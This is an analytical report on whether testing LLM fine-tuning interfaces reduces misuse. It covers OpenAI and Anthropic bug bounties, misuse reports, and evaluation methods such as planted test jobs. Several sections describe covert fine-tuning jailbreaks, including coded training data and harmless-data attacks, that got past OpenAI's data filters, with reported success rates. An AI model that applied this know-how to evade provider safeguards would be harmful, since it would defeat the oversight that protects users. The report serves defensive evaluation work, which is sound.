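| Step | Evidence | Main reason for the grade |
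|---|---|---|
| A test finds a flaw | Strong | Several teams broke OpenAI's service in different ways |
| The company fixes it or limits access | Moderate | OpenAI blocked one team's data and restricted GPT-4, but announced no fix for a flaw it paid for in 2025 |
| The fix lasts | Moderate for openly harmful data, weak for covert attacks | OpenAI still blocked openly harmful data in 2025, but a type of covert attack from 2024 still worked |
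| Attackers don't simply switch methods | Weak | A few cases, which point in different directions |
| Harm falls | Very weak | Company misuse reports don't measure harm done through these interfaces |

If each step had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had, all five would hold only 33% of the time.

### Flaws found after release

Researchers kept finding flaws after OpenAI opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to all paying developers in August 2024. In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) reported a covert attack that made fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku answer most of a standard set of harmful requests. They told OpenAI on January 17, 2025, and filed a formal bug report six days later. On February 21, OpenAI paid them a bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI's fine-tuning team and Anthropic both confirmed that they understood the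 problem and agreed to publication, but neither company's statement mentions a fix. The payment is good evidence that OpenAI took the report seriously, but it doesn't show whether the same attack would still have worked a month later.

In the same experiments, older attacks worked less well than they had in 2023. OpenAI's filter blocked openly harmful data of the kind it had accepted from Qi and colleagues that year. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a type of attack that uses no openly harmful data, which had worked very well for Qi and colleagues on GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o answered 8.6% of harmful requests before this tuning and 1.3% after it. Kazdan and colleagues suspected that OpenAI moderated tuned models more strictly than ordinary ones.

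This is only moderate evidence that the older defences still worked. The model and the training data differed from those of 2023, so GPT-4o may simply have been harder to break this way. Kazdan and colleagues also write that they tested no other attacks on commercial models, which is hard to reconcile with the results they report.

Covert attacks have been harder to stop. Two of the attacks that got past OpenAI's checks in the 2025 audit by Egler and colleagues used a code, like the one Halawi and colleagues had published in 2024. Li and colleagues count coded data as one of four types of attack through fine-tuning interfaces. The others exploit information the interface reveals, combine fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt, or use purely harmless data. A filter that stops one type may not stop the others. Murphy and colleagues argued that companies urgently needed better defences before opening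 even more capable models to fine-tuning.

OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data was strict by 2025. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that the company rejected a whole job if it flagged a single example, and that it blocked the researchers' early attempts.

Such a rule needs a precise filter. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 9.8% of the ordinary data that Kazdan and colleagues started from. Under a one-strike rule using that tool, a harmless file of 50 such examples would pass less than 1% of the time. OpenAI presumably used a different filter or a higher threshold for fine-tuning.

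Better checks on fine-tuning jobs also don't affect models that customers have already tuned, unless the provider checks those models again. OpenAI scheduled the removal of tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for October 23, 2026. A harmful model that passed the checks in late 2023 could therefore have stayed in use for about three years. Removing the model ends that risk whether or not anyone found the flaw.

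### How companies handle reports

In the clearest public example of a fix so far, OpenAI blocked the data from Zhan and colleagues. Outsiders know this only because another team tried the data again. Ordinary software has a better system, in which many known flaws get a public identifier called a CVE number.

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) states that jailbreaks don't get CVE numbers and rarely earn bounties. The researchers reported a prompting attack they had found to several companies. They wrote to Anthropic in April and May 2026 but got no meaningful feedback. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and passed the findings to the responsible teams. Companies may handle fine-tuning flaws differently from prompting attacks, as OpenAI did with Kazdan and colleagues.

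It's unclear how OpenAI's bounty rules apply to fine-tuning flaws. In 2024 the company's page on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounty programmes, excluded jailbreaks because model safety problems aren't discrete bugs that it can fix directly. The payment to Kazdan and colleagues in February 2025 looks like an exception. OpenAI may have seen their finding as a flaw in the service rather than in the model, but it hasn't explained the decision.

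The safety bug bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March also excludes jailbreaks, and the announcement doesn't mention fine-tuning. The programme covers hijacked AI agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. OpenAI may reward other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix.

Under these rules, a way to regain access after a ban should qualify. A check of a fine-tuning job that missed one of the customer's checkpoints might also qualify, since OpenAI could fix it by testing every checkpoint, but the researcher would have to show a direct path to harm. A covert attack with no simple fix probably wouldn't qualify, although such flaws are the most likely to last.

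OpenAI offers larger rewards for work on biological risk. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten dangerous questions in a fresh chat. In 2026 OpenAI turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The 2025 challenge tested prompting, so a researcher who could get the same answers only by fine-tuning a model would not clearly have qualified for the prize.

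### What misuse reports contain

Companies' reports on misuse are a natural place to look for harm done through fine-tuning interfaces. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes seven operations: two scams, an apparent attempt to recruit American officials and analysts, and four covert influence campaigns. None involved fine-tuning. The people behind them prompted OpenAI's models to translate messages, write social media posts and edit internal documents.

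The cyber and scam cases in OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, also involved prompting. OpenAI's models refused openly malicious requests, so a Russian-speaking malware developer asked for innocent-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group stole emails from government and diplomatic organisations. In another, criminals stole data from companies and threatened to publish it. Both groups used Claude as an agent to do much of the work, and Anthropic does not mention fine-tuning in its account of either case.

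No provider monitors open-weight models for misuse. In OpenAI's February report, a user the company linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines. OpenAI couldn't confirm this and didn't specify whether the teams had retrained the models.

### Why the reports may be silent

Much of the explanation is probably that attackers rarely use fine-tuning. They don't need a model without refusals for translation, sales pitches or routine code, and fine-tuning costs money and gives the provider a file to inspect. An attacker who can get the same help by rewording a request has little reason to fine-tune a model.

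The reports are also a poor sample. If one operation in ten had involved fine-tuning, seven operations chosen at random would include no such case 48% of the time. And OpenAI didn't choose its seven at random. Many of its cases concern ChatGPT accounts, including the one in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026). Customers fine-tune models through the API, not ChatGPT, so a report mostly about ChatGPT could easily miss operations that used fine-tuning.

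Poor detection could hide other cases. A provider that can't recognise a covert attack when it checks the fine-tuning job may not recognise the resulting model's harmful answers either. Stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the provider, make misuse even harder to detect. One hacktivist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing its traffic with that of the keys' real owners.

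A thief with the right key could also use the owner's tuned models. If benign fine-tuning had made the pest-control firm's model refuse less, the thief could exploit that without submitting a fine-tuning job. A thief might also get around OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service to new customers by using a key stolen from an organisation that could still train models.

Companies may also know of cases that they don't publish. Anthropic writes that it chose its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. A major attack with a fine-tuned model would have been novel, so its absence from the published cases would be slightly reassuring. But a company might keep such a case private to avoid advertising the flaw before it was fixed. Amazon, which runs the fine-tuning service for Claude 3 Haiku, might be the first to notice an attack with that model.

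Even a complete list of malicious operations would leave out harm caused by careless customers. If the pest-control firm's chatbot gave a visitor dangerous advice, nobody at the firm would have intended it, so a team looking for spies and fraudsters would have no reason to investigate.

### Whether attackers switch to something else

In October 2025 the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, so OpenAI concluded that the operation had gone ahead without its model. The planners may have used another model or done the work themselves.

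Bans don't always keep users out for long. A Russian operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024 later returned to ChatGPT and, according to OpenAI, also used other companies' tools to make videos.

Freely available models make switching easier. In September 2026 Scale AI sent 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse to six models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model gave offensive cyber guidance specific enough to act on for 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%. An AI judge graded the answers. Scale AI sells red-teaming, so it has an interest in how people see these risks.

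The test measured whether a model gave a usable answer, not how far that answer would get an attacker. An open-weight model might give a usable answer to a request for a simple attack but fail at a difficult one. The benefit of securing an interface depends on that difference in capability. Suppose the safeguards stop B attackers, each of whom would have succeeded with probability p using a tuned closed model. If a share s of them switch to an open-weight model that gives them a probability q, the safeguards prevent

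B(p − sq)

successful attacks. With 60 attackers and p = 10%, that is six attacks if nobody switches. If everyone switches and the open-weight model gives them a 9% chance, the safeguards prevent only 0.6 attacks. If it gives them a 1% chance, they prevent 5.4.

For much everyday misuse, access to a stronger model probably adds little harm. One Russian operator used ChatGPT to write seven tweets in a single batch, and different accounts then posted at least six of them. The most popular got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. A stronger model would have made little difference to this campaign, so blocking access to one would have prevented little harm.

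Difficult cyberattacks may be different. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. This attacker, at least, seems to have thought the available models weren't good enough. The wider trade in stolen API keys is weaker evidence of a capability gap, because a stolen key also lets a criminal use computing for free and under someone else's name.

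The gap also depends on which models customers can tune. Keeping a determined attacker away from a model as old and small as Claude 3 Haiku would prevent little severe harm. But securing an interface to a frontier model would matter much more, at least until open-weight models caught up.

Substitution matters much less for accidents. A careless customer isn't looking for a dangerous model, so they have no reason to switch to another one when the job check catches the problem. Someone who plants data in a firm's training set is targeting that firm's model, so they can't get the same result by downloading a different one. Testing for these failures can therefore be worthwhile even when malicious customers have good alternatives.

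### Comparing tested and untested releases

The outside tests of GPT-4 and GPT-4o fine-tuning measured whether attacks worked, not how much harm followed, so they can't show whether a tested interface leads to less harm than an untested one. Comparing past releases would also be misleading, because companies probably do the most testing on the models they worry about most. Those releases could then have more misuse than others even if testing reduces it.

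For a fairer comparison, a provider could choose at random which approved customers get a new interface first, or which get an additional safeguard, and compare the groups after a few months. It should randomise only between options it already considers acceptable, since it would be wrong to leave some customers without a safeguard it knows they need.

Serious misuse is so rare that a study comparing accounts with and without a safeguard would need very large groups. If one account in 1,000 misused the service and the safeguard halved that rate, each group would need about 47,000 accounts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI had reported only thousands of organisations using its fine-tuning service by 2024.

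The study would be practical if it measured a more common outcome, such as whether a fine-tuned model is unsafe. Reviewers could examine a random sample of the jobs that passed every check. If 2% of the models in one group were unsafe and 1% in the other, about 2,300 jobs per group would be enough to detect the difference. The provider would then know whether the safeguard reduces the number of unsafe models in use, but not how much harm those models would have done.

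Both groups also need the same monitoring. If the group with the safeguard has a better monitor, the provider will find more misuse there and could wrongly conclude that the safeguard made things worse.

### Planting test jobs in the live service

A provider can find out how much its checks miss by having staff submit harmful fine-tuning jobs from accounts that the monitoring team doesn't recognise. Staff would then record whether each job gets through, how long the account stays open and whether anyone notices the tuned model in use. The last two are hard to measure before release.

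A hundred jobs would give a useful estimate. If 20 passed every check, the 95% Wilson interval for the true pass rate would be 13% to 29%. The provider would have to keep the resulting models away from customers and delete them afterwards.

Planted jobs would also help explain why misuse reports contain so few cases. Suppose a provider finds no real attacks in a year. If it catches 80% of planted jobs, it would have only a 4% chance of missing both of two real attacks, so misuse is probably rare. If it catches 5%, it would have a 5% chance of missing every attack even if there had been 58. This assumes that real attackers are about as easy to catch as the staff who imitate them. Skilled attackers are probably harder to catch, so the planted jobs should include the best covert attacks available.

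### Retesting old attacks

A provider could measure how long its fixes last by keeping every attack that has ever worked and rerunning them all after each new model, filter or training method. Each retest would use both the original data and new data of the same type. If a filter blocks all 20 original files but only six of 20 new ones, it has learned to recognise those particular files rather than the attack.

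Repeated tests would also show how many months a fix typically keeps working. Outside researchers can do some of this testing, but they rarely know when a company changed its filters, so they can't easily tell whether a fix failed or was never made. A provider could publish the date of each change and the share of attacks blocked before and after it without revealing how any attack works.

### Sharing data on incidents

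No single company can tell whether a banned user has moved to a competitor. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation that OpenAI linked to a group OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI credited Anthropic's detailed reporting for the link. If companies shared information regularly, rather than relying on chance discoveries like this one, they could estimate how often attackers switch.

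Anthropic has already done part of the work needed for a shared record of misuse. It analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and summarised the activity on each. A shared record could add whether the user had prompted an ordinary model, used a fine-tuned one or mentioned running an open-weight one. It could also note which safeguard caught the user, whether the same person later appeared elsewhere, and what harm investigators could confirm.

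Confirming harm would be the hardest part. In one scam in OpenAI's February report, the scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. Banks and police might know more about the losses, but they usually wouldn't know which model had written the scam messages.

The companies would also have to report how many tuned models were in use. Ten confirmed cases would be alarming among 1,000 tuned models but much less so among 500,000.
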